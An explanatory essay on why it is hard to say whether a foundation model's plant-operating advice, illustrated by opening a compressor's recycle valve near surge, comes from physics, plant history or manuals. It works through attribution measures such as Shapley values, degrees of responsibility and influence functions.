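# Why it is hard to tell whether a single trained network's industrial recommendation comes from physics, historical data or documents

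## Industrial recommendations and the three kinds of source

An industrial recommendation is advice that software gives to the people who run a plant, such as to open a valve, clean a heat exchanger or stop a pump before its bearing fails. Most such software does one job for one machine. Several companies and research groups now want to replace these narrow tools with a foundation model, a neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. If the data includes simulations, plant records and manuals, an engineer who receives the network's advice has reason to ask where it came from.

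A network's recommendation can come from three kinds of source: physics, meaning the laws that govern gas, heat and metal; historical data, meaning whatever the plant's instruments and staff have recorded over the years; and documents, meaning the manuals, standards and operating procedures. "Come from" also has several meanings, and the source of a recommendation can differ depending on which one is used.

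### A compressor close to surge

A centrifugal compressor raises the pressure of a gas by flinging it outward from a spinning wheel. If the flow drops below a minimum while the pressure downstream stays high, the wheel can no longer push gas against that pressure, and the gas runs backwards through the machine. The downstream pressure then falls, forward flow returns, and the cycle starts again, often within a second or two. Engineers call this surge. Each reversal shakes the shaft and heats the gas, and repeated surging can destroy bearings and seals. The usual protection is a recycle valve, which keeps up the flow through the wheel by sending some of the compressed gas back to the inlet. Opening the valve costs money, because the compressor compresses the same gas twice and less of it reaches the customer.

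Suppose an assistant advises the operator to open the recycle valve (the figures here are illustrative). At the present speed and pressure, surge begins when the inlet flow falls to 5,000 cubic metres per hour. The flow is now 5,400 and dropping, so the remaining margin is

$$\frac{5400 - 5000}{5000} = 8\%.$$

That is the physical reason to open the valve. The historical reason comes from the plant's archive, where instruments showed the same combination of falling inlet flow and rising discharge pressure on eleven earlier occasions, seven of which ended in a shutdown within the hour. The manufacturer's manual also requires a margin of at least 10 percent, which here means 5,500 cubic metres per hour.

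Any one of these would justify the advice. All three support it, but this does not show which of them the assistant used, since a network trained on the archive alone could have produced the same words.

The sources also overlap before anyone trains a network. The manufacturer derived the margin in the manual from the physics of the wheel and from tests. The archive records the behavior of a machine that obeys physics, whether or not anyone wrote the equations down. A technician's note about a shutdown is both historical data and a document. The three labels describe how information reaches a developer, and the same fact can arrive in all three ways.

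### How each source enters training

A neural network is a long calculation. Its inputs are numbers, such as sensor readings or words converted to numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the outcome on to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. A small network has about a million weights, and a large language model has many billions. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

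Training changes the weights by a procedure called gradient descent. The developer feeds in a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the error in the network's output. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

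Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The program repeats the step over many batches, and the rule does not record where a batch came from. A batch of simulator output and a page of the compressor manual can change the same weights, and each step starts from values changed by all the earlier ones. Most of the difficulty of attribution arises because the sources are mixed in this way and the finished file holds only the final values.

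Physics can enter this process in more than one form, the simplest being simulated data. For example, an engineer can run a compressor simulator thousands of times at different speeds, gas compositions and valve positions and save the results as tables. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a report on options for the US Department of Energy, lists simulations as one way to generate a training corpus. Unless the developer labels the simulated pressures in the corpus, the network receives them in the same form as measured ones.

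A developer can also write an equation into the training objective. Lee and Su (2025), in *Rethinking industrial artificial intelligence*, describe physics-informed neural networks, which incorporate physical laws into the learning process and are useful where data are scarce but prior knowledge exists. For the compressor, a suitable law is the mass balance of the gas in the discharge piping. If more gas enters than leaves, the pressure rises:

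$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{a^2}{V}\,(\dot m_{\text{in}} - \dot m_{\text{out}})$$

with $p$ the pressure, $V$ the volume of the piping, $a$ the speed of sound in the gas and $\dot m$ the mass flows. The developer inserts the network's own predictions into both sides, calls the mismatch $r$, and trains on

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\, r^2$$

averaged over many points in time, where $\lambda$ sets how much the equation counts against the measurements. Predictions that break the mass balance now raise the loss. The equation does not itself become part of the network, though. It pushes the weights towards values whose predictions tend to respect the balance, and no step in the procedure guarantees that they will respect it in conditions outside the training data. The National Academies go a step further and propose coupling language models directly to the Department's simulation codes, so that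 the simulator helps to compute the loss during training.

A textbook sentence such as "Surge occurs when flow falls below a critical value" describes physics, but it is also part of a document. The network is trained to predict each next word in the sentence, which does not require being able to calculate a surge flow.

Most historical data consists of time-stamped sensor readings of temperature, pressure and flow. A common method is to hide some of the readings and train the network to fill them in. Özden (2026), in *PROMETHEUS*, a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University, did this with five years of data from a crude distillation unit, the column in which a refinery first separates crude oil. Maintenance logs are also historical data, but they enter as text. They record what instruments miss, such as what a technician found on opening a machine's casing.

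Operators and automatic controllers open the compressor's recycle valve well before surge, so a typical plant archive contains many approaches to surge and very few surges. A network trained on it learns the machine's behaviour and its operators' habits together.

Documents enter training as text, and in engineering also as drawings. Lee and Su list reports, manuals, research papers and maintenance logs as the places where industrial expertise is usually stored in unstructured form. Training on a manual adjusts the network's weights so that it is more likely to produce certain words after certain others, but the weights may not retain the page number or revision date.

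The term "foundation model" covers all of this. *Foundation Models Shift Paradigms for Engineering and Energy*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, lists engineering documentation, sensor streams, simulation outputs and scientific literature as examples of training data. After this pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller data set for a specific task, such as predicting a reservoir's performance. The definition concerns the breadth of the data and the reuse of the trained model, so the finished product may be one network or several.

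### The case for a single network

A single trained network, also called a monolithic model, has one set of weights trained on all the sources together. It turns inputs into a recommendation without stages that anyone could inspect separately. In the compressor case, it takes readings and a question and outputs "open the recycle valve".

A modular system divides the work among separately built parts that pass results to one another. A calculator uses the compressor's performance map to compute the 8 percent margin. A statistical model returns the seven shutdowns in eleven. A search tool finds the 10 percent rule in the manual. An orchestrator, usually a language model, chooses which tools to call and combines their results. Developers can log each result, so many engineers expect such systems to be easier to audit.

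The main reason to prefer a single network is transfer, the hope that training on one thing improves performance on another. A compressor, its motor, its cooler and the column it feeds are physically connected, so a model of only one of them leaves out what the others are doing. Özden objects that the process industries deploy task-specific models which treat one physical plant as disconnected parts. His alternative, Prometheus, is a network of only 1.6 million weights that takes in all the sensor channels together. In short-range forecasting it beat every competing model on all 38 channels, with a mean R² of 0.76 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Its lead was widest on the flow and level channels, which depend strongly on one another and where every competitor scored below zero. When whole channels were missing, the network reconstructed them from the remaining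 ones with a mean R² of 0.84. After fine-tuning, it also estimated a quality measure of heavy diesel more accurately than the specialist model already in service.

These results show good transfer among the sensors and tasks of one distillation unit. They don't show whether training on manuals improves predictions from sensors, or whether training on simulations improves the handling of maintenance logs. Transfer of that kind would justify putting all three sources into one set of weights. Özden also takes the reconstruction of missing channels as a sign that the network has captured the unit's thermodynamics. It may have, but the pretraining data came from the plant's own records, so part of the reconstruction score could come from regularities that the control system imposes, such as a valve that always follows a certain level.

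The other attraction is that each plant needs less engineering work. In a conventional project, engineers label new data and build a new model almost from scratch at each site. According to JPT, a pretrained model should need only relatively small data sets for each new task. Segall, who leads the Siemens project, argues in *Industrial Foundation Models Are Transforming Engineering and Manufacturing* (2025) that such a model would give engineers the knowledge of the whole industry instead of only their own experience. A new plant whose compressor has never tripped could then benefit from experience of trips in hundreds of other compressors.

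Some arguments for industrial foundation models are not about how many networks to use. Peter Koerte, who heads Siemens' Smart Infrastructure division, told Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe’s industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, that general language models fail in engineering because words are too imprecise and an invented calculation causes real trouble. That is a reason to train on engineering data, but it is at least as good a reason to use a calculator for the calculations.

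Proponents of large foundation models acknowledge that the models' predictions can be hard to explain. JPT lists this "black box" character among their major weaknesses, since engineers often cannot tell why a model made a given prediction and so have trouble spotting when it relies on accidental correlations. Segall includes explainability among the requirements for an industrial model but leaves open how to meet it.

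### Which announced models are one network

Prometheus is a single network in the strict sense, but it trains on one kind of source. The best-known commercial project, Siemens's Industrial Foundation Model, is intended to train on very broad data, but outsiders cannot determine its architecture. Siemens (2025) announced the model in March 2025 at the Hannover Messe trade fair. It is developing the model with Microsoft to process 3D models, 2D drawings, industrial data and technical specifications, and to give recommendations based on them. Automation World's *Siemens Bets Big on Industrial AI's Future with Altair Acquisition* (2025) put the planned training data at 150 petabytes. According to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral carried in June 2025, Siemens was disclosing little about how it was creating the model.

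Siemens' *Teaching AI to speak the language of Engineering and Manufacturing* describes a large GPT-type generative model fine-tuned for industry, which sounds like one network. But the model in the post also connects directly to robotic simulators and factory layout tools, which are separate programs, so it is unclear whether the whole system counts as a single network. The post's examples come from machining and production planning, which are quite different from operating a compressor in a process plant.

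As of October 2026 the model was still in development, according to Forsdick. Siemens was still gathering data for it from manufacturers, who keep ownership of their data and receive access to the model in return. Siemens (2025) presented an earlier alliance with machine-tool makers such as Trumpf and Grob as progress towards the model. The company's public emphasis has since moved to systems of many parts. Forrester's *Siemens RXD Summit 2026* describes Siemens presenting an "industrial AI operating system" that joins data, software, hardware and automation, with little stress on the performance of any foundation model. Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, reports that the company is developing agents to schedule production, with digital twins (simulated copies of the factory) checking each schedule before release. This arrangement is modular whatever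 network the agent uses, because one component proposes the schedule and another checks it.

*Foundation Models for the Process Industry* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a perspective article in the journal *Engineering*, proposes ProcessFM, a framework for refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Its abstract outlines the framework, summarises capabilities and applications, and lists open problems. The abstract reports no trained network, so ProcessFM is best read as a research programme.

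Elsewhere, the word "foundation" refers to different designs. Lee and Su's proposed unified foundation framework consists of a knowledge module, a data module and a model module that exchange results. Imubit, a vendor of plant optimisation software, sells a Foundation Process Model that engineers build from years of one plant's process data. The engineers apply first principles when they prepare the data and when they check the trained model, so physics influences the product partly through human judgement. *Industrial Foundation Models (IFMs)*, a review in the *Journal of Manufacturing Systems*, lists retrieval-augmented generation among the field's key technologies. With retrieval, a system looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model with the question, so the design again includes a separate database.

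According to the published descriptions, none of these projects has yet produced a single network trained on simulations, plant records and manuals together. Some developers state this as a goal, and others are getting close to it. Attribution is already a problem, though, because the language model inside a layered product was pretrained on physics, accident reports and manuals, and can draw on them regardless of what its tools return.

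### Why an engineer asks for the origin

If the advice about the compressor is wrong, the plant could open the valve and lose output for a week even though the machine was never near surge. The right repair depends on the source of the error.

The simulator may have assumed the gas for which the plant was designed, while the plant now runs a lighter one that shifts the onset of surge. Somebody then has to correct the simulator, generate the data again and retrain the network. Or the seven shutdowns in the archive may all date from one winter when a faulty flow meter tripped the machine. In that case the equations are fine, and the remedy is to remove or reweight those records and look for better ones. Or the manual may predate the wheel that the plant fitted three years ago, so that the 10 percent rule refers to a part no longer in use. Fixing that requires the current revision and a way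 to make sure the old rule no longer affects the advice.

Correcting the wrong source leaves the fault in place and can do harm. If the manual was at fault but an engineer blames the archive and deletes the seven shutdowns, the deletion removes a real warning. Opening the valve unnecessarily wastes energy and output, but failing to open it when needed can wreck the machine. An engineer who cannot find the origin of a bad recommendation will therefore tend to leave the valve open and accept the losses from recycling gas.

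## What it means for a recommendation to come from a source

A maintenance engineer who asks whether the advice came from the manual may want to know if replacing the manual would change the advice. A safety inspector who asks the same question may only want to know whether the advice agrees with the manual. The right answer can be yes for one and no for the other.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out the same ambiguity in research on language models, where "attribution" names two separate techniques. One finds a text that supports an answer, and the other finds the training data that led the model to give it. "Coming from a source" has three more meanings for an industrial assistant, because it also receives readings and documents with each question, computes something from them and may keep a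 log.

### Five meanings of "came from"

Let $D$ be all the training data, $A$ the training procedure, and $x$ everything the assistant receives with a question, including sensor readings and any attached pages. Training produces the weights $A(D)$, and the network with those weights gives the advice $f_{A(D)}(x)$.

Training influence is how the recommendation would change if some data had been absent from training. For a manual $M$, it is the difference between

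$$f_{A(D)}(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_{A(D\setminus M)}(x).$$

Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and show that it requires deciding what counts as a change. Most research measures the change in loss. If leaving the manual out of training lowers the probability of "open the recycle valve" from 95 to 70 percent, the loss on that answer rises, so the manual contributed. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the two answers instead. By that measure, the manual contributed nothing if the networks trained with and without it both advise opening the valve.

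Data can have training influence on a recommendation without bearing on the question. Suppose a network advises opening a valve, but would have advised waiting if it had been trained without a chapter on lubrication. This could happen if the chapter shifted weights that the network also uses for surge. The chapter gives no reason to open a valve, the network applies nothing from it, and nobody attached it to the question or kept a list of the training files. The advice then comes from the chapter only in the sense of training influence.

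Input dependence is how the recommendation would change if someone altered or removed something supplied with the question. Only $x$ changes and the weights stay fixed, so a second run is enough to test it. Researchers test citations this way, by deleting the cited passage and asking again. Input dependence can also be accidental. Suppose an engineer attaches a lubrication page headed "WARNING", and the network advises opening the valve only when it receives that word. The network reacts to the heading without applying the page's content, so its advice depends on a page that was not in the training data, has nothing to do with surge and appears in no log.

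Mechanism is the computation inside the network that produced the recommendation. In this sense, the advice comes from physics if the network computes something equivalent to the surge margin and the advice depends on the result. It comes from history if the network matches the readings to a pattern from past shutdowns. A network might learn from the archive alone to compute the margin, with no simulations in training and no calculation attached to the question. If the flow meter then reads 1,000 cubic metres per hour too low, so that the true flow is 6,400 and the true margin is 28 percent, the physics of the machine gives no reason to open the valve. In that case, if nobody logs anything, the advice comes from physics only in its mechanism.

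Support is agreement between a source and the recommendation, whether or not the network used the source. Worledge and colleagues call it corroborative attribution and list three tests for it: the source contains the same words, the answer paraphrases the source, or the answer follows logically from the source. The compressor manual fails the first test because it contains a rule about margins but no instruction to open the valve now. It passes the third only when combined with the flow reading, since applying the 10 percent rule requires knowing that the margin is 8 percent.

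Worledge and colleagues note that support doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would support the same answer from another model. The manual can therefore support the advice even if the network never used it. Researchers call a citation or explanation faithful when it names what actually determined the output. Suppose the developer trained the network only on the archive and never gave it the manual, and the network recognised the pattern of earlier shutdowns. If the assistant then cites the manual, the citation is accurate but not faithful, because the advice came from the archive.

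Recorded provenance is a log of which data, tools and model versions produced each result. A log can correctly show that the assistant fetched a page before answering, even if the page did not affect the answer. If the page is about lubrication, was never used in training and can be deleted without changing the advice, only the log connects it to the advice.

These meanings also require different checks. An engineer can check support by reading the source and provenance by opening the log. To test input dependence, the engineer has to run the network again with changed inputs, and to test training influence, they have to train another network. Checking the mechanism requires examining the network's computation.

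### Dividing the credit among the sources

A vendor might want to report that a recommendation is 60 percent physics, 30 percent history and 10 percent documents. Defining these percentages requires knowing what the assistant would do with every combination of sources. Let $N$ be the set of all three sources. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S) = 1$ if the assistant still advises opening the valve with only the sources in $S$, and $v(S) = 0$ if it does not. Assume it does not give this advice without any sources, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Three sources have eight subsets, so measuring training influence requires comparing eight differently trained networks, while measuring input dependence requires running one network eight times.

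The leave-one-out effect of source $i$ compares having everything with having everything else:

$$\Delta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by lining up the players in random order, with every order equally likely. Each player adds something to what the players ahead of it could achieve, and the player's value is the average of that addition over all orders. For $n$ sources this gives

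$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. Symmetry requires equal values for players that make the same difference in every combination. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total, which here is 1. Additivity requires a player's value in two games played together to equal the sum of its values in each game.

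Suppose any one of the three sources is enough to produce the recommendation. Removing one source leaves the other two, so the recommendation stays the same and each source has a leave-one-out effect of 0. The Shapley value averages what a source adds over all the orders in which the three can be added. The first source added raises the value from 0 to 1, and the later ones add nothing. Each source comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

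If the advice requires all three sources, removing any one of them stops it, so the leave-one-out effect is 1 for each. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses this game to show why paying people by their marginal contribution is tricky, since everybody is essential and so everybody's contribution equals the whole. With three sources, the effects add up to 3 for one piece of advice. If the sources are added in a random order, only the last one completes the set, and each comes last in a third of the orders, so the Shapley value is again 1/3 each.

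Correcting an outdated manual can stop the advice if the advice requires all three sources, but not if any one is enough, because the simulations and the archive still produce it. The Shapley values are the same in both cases. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, but it gives 0 to both a redundant source and an irrelevant one, such as a manual for a different machine.

A better formula for shares would not fix this. When the three sources are interchangeable, symmetry requires their values to be equal and efficiency requires them to add up to 1, so any rule with both properties gives each source 1/3. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026), a paper on auditing collections of AI models, proves the related result that a model whose behaviour is an exact mixture of the others' can still have a positive Shapley value. This is because the Shapley value is designed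 to share rewards fairly and does not identify what an operator could remove without loss.

The algebra shows where the information disappears. Let $p$, $h$ and $m$ be 1 when physics, history and the manual are present and 0 when they are absent. If any one is enough,

$$v = p + h + m - ph - pm - hm + phm,$$

and if the advice requires all three, $v = phm$. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use an expansion of this kind to divide credit among cooperating language models. The Shapley value splits the coefficient of each term equally among the members of that term. For physics, the longer expression gives $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, and the shorter one gives $\tfrac13$ directly. The negative terms record that the sources overlap, and the sum hides them.

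An auditor can therefore publish the coefficients, or all eight values of $v$, next to the shares. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), a comparison of programs that search for documents, similarly reports Shapley values together with a signed measure for each pair of programs. The measure is positive when the two are redundant and negative when together they provide something that neither provides alone.

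The eight values can themselves be hard to interpret. Each source comes first in a third of the orders, and for training influence, its contribution in those orders depends on a network trained on that source alone. A network trained only on simulated pressures, with no text, would not be a working assistant, and neither would one trained only on manuals, with no readings. Both still count towards the average.

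### Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when several causes were present and each would have been enough on its own. The simplest test of causation, whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, fails in such cases. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election won by 11 votes to 0. Changing any one vote would not have altered the result, so by this test no individual vote caused it.

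Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by allowing hypothetical changes elsewhere. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B would depend on A after some change to the other circumstances, with conditions that rule out changes which create a dependence of their own. Had five of the other ten voters switched sides, the remaining vote would have decided the election, so every vote was a cause. Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility is

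$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause. Each voter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election. In a 6–5 election, each member of the majority has a degree of 1.

For the compressor, a change means removing a source. If any one of the three sources suffices, an auditor has to remove two before the advice depends on the remaining one, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If the advice requires all three, it already depends on each of them, so each has a degree of 1. Degrees of responsibility therefore distinguish redundant sources from jointly necessary ones, and they give an irrelevant source 0. They don't always add up to 1, so an auditor can't present them as percentages of the advice.

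| What the advice requires | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two sources | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| All three sources | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Physics and either of the others | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| History only | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

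Each cell lists physics, history and the manual in that order. The case that needs physics and either history or the manual has the same form as a market in Shapley's paper, where one trader has a left glove, two have right gloves, and only a pair is worth a dollar. The owner of the left glove gets two thirds of the dollar, and each of the others gets a sixth. Shapley notes that under pure competition the price of a right glove would fall to zero, which is also the value leave-one-out gives it.

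None of these measures detects pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Once the model also includes which rock hits, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility then rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the modeller excludes situations in which Billy throws and misses.

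A network could work in the same way. It might calculate a small surge margin and therefore advise opening the valve, while a second route through the weights would produce the same advice from past shutdowns if the calculation failed. The table of $v$ would be the same as if both routes had contributed equally. An auditor who varies only the sources has a model like the one that contains only the two throws and the bottle, and has to examine the mechanism to learn which route produced the advice.

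"One third physics" can mean a Shapley share, a degree of responsibility or a probability. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what the person knew. Similarly, an auditor who is sure that exactly one source produced the recommendation, but has no idea which, could write "one third" beside each source to describe only the auditor's uncertainty.

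### Sources that depend on one another

So far the auditor could add or remove each source separately, but in a real plant, engineers often calibrate the simulator on the plant's history. Suppose the uncalibrated simulator put the onset of surge at 4,700 cubic metres per hour, and engineers used the archive to correct it to 5,000. The developer then trains a network on the corrected simulations, the archive and the manual, and the network advises opening the valve whenever the margin is below 10 percent.

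To measure the effect of history, an auditor deletes the archive and retrains. The simulated tables still contain the corrected figure, so the margin is still 8 percent, the advice stays and the leave-one-out effect of history is 0. Another auditor reasons that without the archive nobody would have corrected the simulator, and regenerates the tables with the old figure. The margin is now

$$\frac{5400-4700}{4700} \approx 15\%,$$

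the network advises waiting, and the effect of history is 1. Both auditors removed history from training, but only one of them also removed what engineers had derived from it.

The manual raises the same problem. Its margin comes from the manufacturer's physics and tests, so deleting every simulation still leaves some results of physics in the training data. Deleting the manual also leaves its rule in the archive, which records operators following it for years by opening the valve at a margin of 10 percent. The filing-cabinet example above required a network that had learned from shutdowns, but one that had learned from the operators' actions could have learned the manual's rule even if the manual was not in its training data.

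Work on retrieved documents faces a milder version of this problem. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the documents behind an answer, and acknowledges that one step assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents gathered for a single question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources of an AI search engine, treats overlapping sources as competitors and gives more credit to the more relevant one. That may be a fair way to reward publishers, but it would be misleading for a plant, because the less relevant source could keep producing the advice after somebody corrected the other.

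The results also depend on how the auditor divides the sources. Suppose any one source is enough for the recommendation. If the auditor counts the manual and an industry standard as two sources, each of the four sources gets 1/4, and the share of documents rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the network is the same. Shapley found that in one of his economic models, splitting players into smaller ones hardly changes the values when each player is already small compared with the whole. That condition is far from met here, because there are only three sources to begin with and each is enough on its own.

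Order can also matter. Jiang and colleagues argue that the same set of agents can have different effects depending on when each one acts, so the set alone does not determine a contribution. Similarly, a network that learns the manual before the simulations may give different advice from one that learns the simulations first. If so, $v(S)$ has no single value until the auditor also fixes the order.

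### Whether physics is a source at all

A developer can remove the archive or the manual from training, but not physics, because the gas obeyed the mass balance on every day the archive covers. The developer can still leave out a set of simulated tables, an equation in the loss, or a textbook. As a question about training, "What would the network advise without physics?" therefore has no answer until somebody names the files or the equation to leave out.

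The word also describes a kind of justification. The small surge margin is an argument for opening the valve, and whether that argument is good doesn't depend on how the network learned to give the advice. It can justify the advice even if the network learned only from the archive. Conversely, a network trained entirely on simulations can give advice that real physics contradicts if the simulator assumes the wrong gas.

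History and documents have the same double sense. Seven shutdowns in eleven similar cases are an argument from experience, and the 10 percent rule is an argument from the manufacturer's authority. Confusing the two senses does less harm here because these arguments usually point to particular records or a particular page, while an argument from physics points to laws that aren't exclusive to any one file. A label such as "physics-based" is informative only if it names the simulator and its version, or makes clear that it refers to the supporting argument.

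### Whether the question has a single answer

The case against a single answer has five premises.

1. To claim that a recommendation came from a source is to claim that some relation holds between them. Training influence, input dependence, mechanism, support and recorded provenance are all relations that people have in mind when they ask.
2. Each of these can hold when the others fail.
3. Leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and degrees of responsibility can give different numbers for the same facts.
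4. The numbers also change with how somebody divides the sources and whether a removal extends to material derived from them.
5. Neither the network nor the wording of the question selects one relation, one measure or one division.

It follows that "Where did this advice come from?" has no single answer.

The second premise follows from the compressor cases, and the third and fourth follow from arithmetic. Someone could dispute the first by arguing that mechanism is the real meaning and the others are substitutes for it. Mechanism is special because it concerns what happened inside the network on this occasion, but knowing it would not help an engineer decide which file to correct. A network that computes the margin from a wrong surge point has a physical mechanism whether the wrong number came from the simulator, the archive or the manual.

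The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because the questioner's purpose often selects a meaning even when the wording does not. Worledge and colleagues argue for choosing the type of attribution by its use, and in a plant the choice is usually clear. An inspector checking compliance needs support. An engineer about to replace the manual needs training influence, or input dependence if the assistant receives the manual with each question. Someone who doubts that the advice would hold for a different gas needs to know the mechanism. If an auditor fixes the meaning in advance, the argument shows only that the original question was incomplete.

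The auditor has to fix the meaning of "comes from" before seeing any results. Otherwise, when any one source would have been enough, a vendor could truthfully report the manual's contribution as either zero or a third, and after an accident could choose whichever number looked better. Even with a fixed meaning, the answer may not name one source, because the correct result may be that any of the three would have been enough. A sufficiently complete question would be: if the developer repeated the training ten times in the same order, without the manual or any text copied from it but with the archive and simulations unchanged, how many of the ten networks would still advise opening the valve at an inlet flow of 5,400 cubic metres per hour?

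## Tracing a recommendation back through training

Answering that question directly means training the network ten more times, which few developers would pay for. Researchers who study training influence therefore look for ways to estimate the effect of retraining. Anyone can retrain a network with a single weight by hand, so such a network shows what these estimates have to get right.

### A fit with three sources

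Suppose the network sets only the opening of the recycle valve. Its input $x$ is the surge margin's shortfall below 10 percent, in percentage points, its output $y$ is the valve opening in percent, and it computes $y = wx$. The simulations contribute the examples $(x, y) = (1,2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. The archive contributes three examples of $(1,1)$, each recording that operators opened the valve by 1 percent when the shortfall was 1. A table in the manual contributes one example, $(1,3)$.

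Training picks the $w$ that minimises the squared error

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 .$$

For each source $s$, let $A_s$ be the sum of its $x_i^2$ and let $w_s$ be the slope that fits this source alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_s A_s w_s}{\sum_s A_s} = \frac{6\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3}{10} = 1.8 .$$

The fitted slope is the average of the sources' individual slopes $w_s$, weighted by $A_s$. The margin is now 8 percent, which is 2 points short, so the network recommends opening the valve by 3.6 percent.

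| Source | Strength $A_s$ | Own slope $w_s$ | Part of the fitted slope | Change in slope after removal and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.300 |
| History | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.343 |
| Documents | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.133 |

Simulation supplies the largest share, 1.2 of the 1.8, but removing the historical archive would change the recommendation most. The network would advise an opening of 4.3 percent without the archive and 3.0 percent without the simulations.

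The two columns disagree because they measure different things. The share depends on the size of $A_s w_s$. The change after removal is

$$\frac{A_s\,(w - w_s)}{A - A_s}, \qquad A = \sum_s A_s,$$

so it also depends on how far the source disagrees with the final fit. If the simulations alone had given a slope equal to the fitted one, removing them would have changed nothing, however many there were.

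The share also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If an auditor measures every slope relative to the operators' habit of 1 percent per point, the fitted slope is 0.8 above that baseline, of which simulation supplies 0.6, documents 0.2 and history nothing. The removal effects stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer them to shares.

The trained network contains none of these numbers, only the value 1.8, which a single source with that slope would also have produced.

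### Estimating a removal without retraining

An influence function uses the gradients at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang brought the method from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) sets out the derivation, which starts by giving one example slightly more weight.

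Let $\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and add an extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one example $z$. At the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$ the gradient is again zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \nabla L(z_i,\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\theta'(0) + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'(0) = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

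Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Every example had weight $1/n$ in the original training, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, and the estimated change in the weights is

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a particular answer $q$ gives the estimated change in that loss:

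$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

If $q$ is the advice to open the valve, a positive result is a prediction that the network would have been less likely to give that advice if it had been trained without $z$.

In the one-weight fit, the gradient of the simulations' loss at the fitted slope is $6\,(1.8-2) = -1.2$. Dividing this by the total curvature, 10, gives an estimated change in slope of −0.12 if the simulations are removed. The same calculation gives +0.24 for history and −0.12 for the manual. All three signs are right, and history still has the largest effect. But the estimates make the simulations and the manual look equally important, while actually removing the simulations changes the slope more than twice as much as removing the manual.

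The estimate is wrong because it divides by the curvature of all the data, 10, even though removing the simulations leaves a curvature of only 4. The true effect of removing a source is therefore 2.5 times the estimate for simulation, 1.43 times for history and 1.11 times for documents. The error is largest for the source that constrains the slope most, which is often the one an engineer most wants to know about.

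### Why a whole source is harder than one example

Removing one simulated run with a shortfall of 1 changes the slope by −0.022. The influence estimate of that change is −0.020, which is close enough for most purposes, but the estimate for removing all the simulations together is 60 percent too small.

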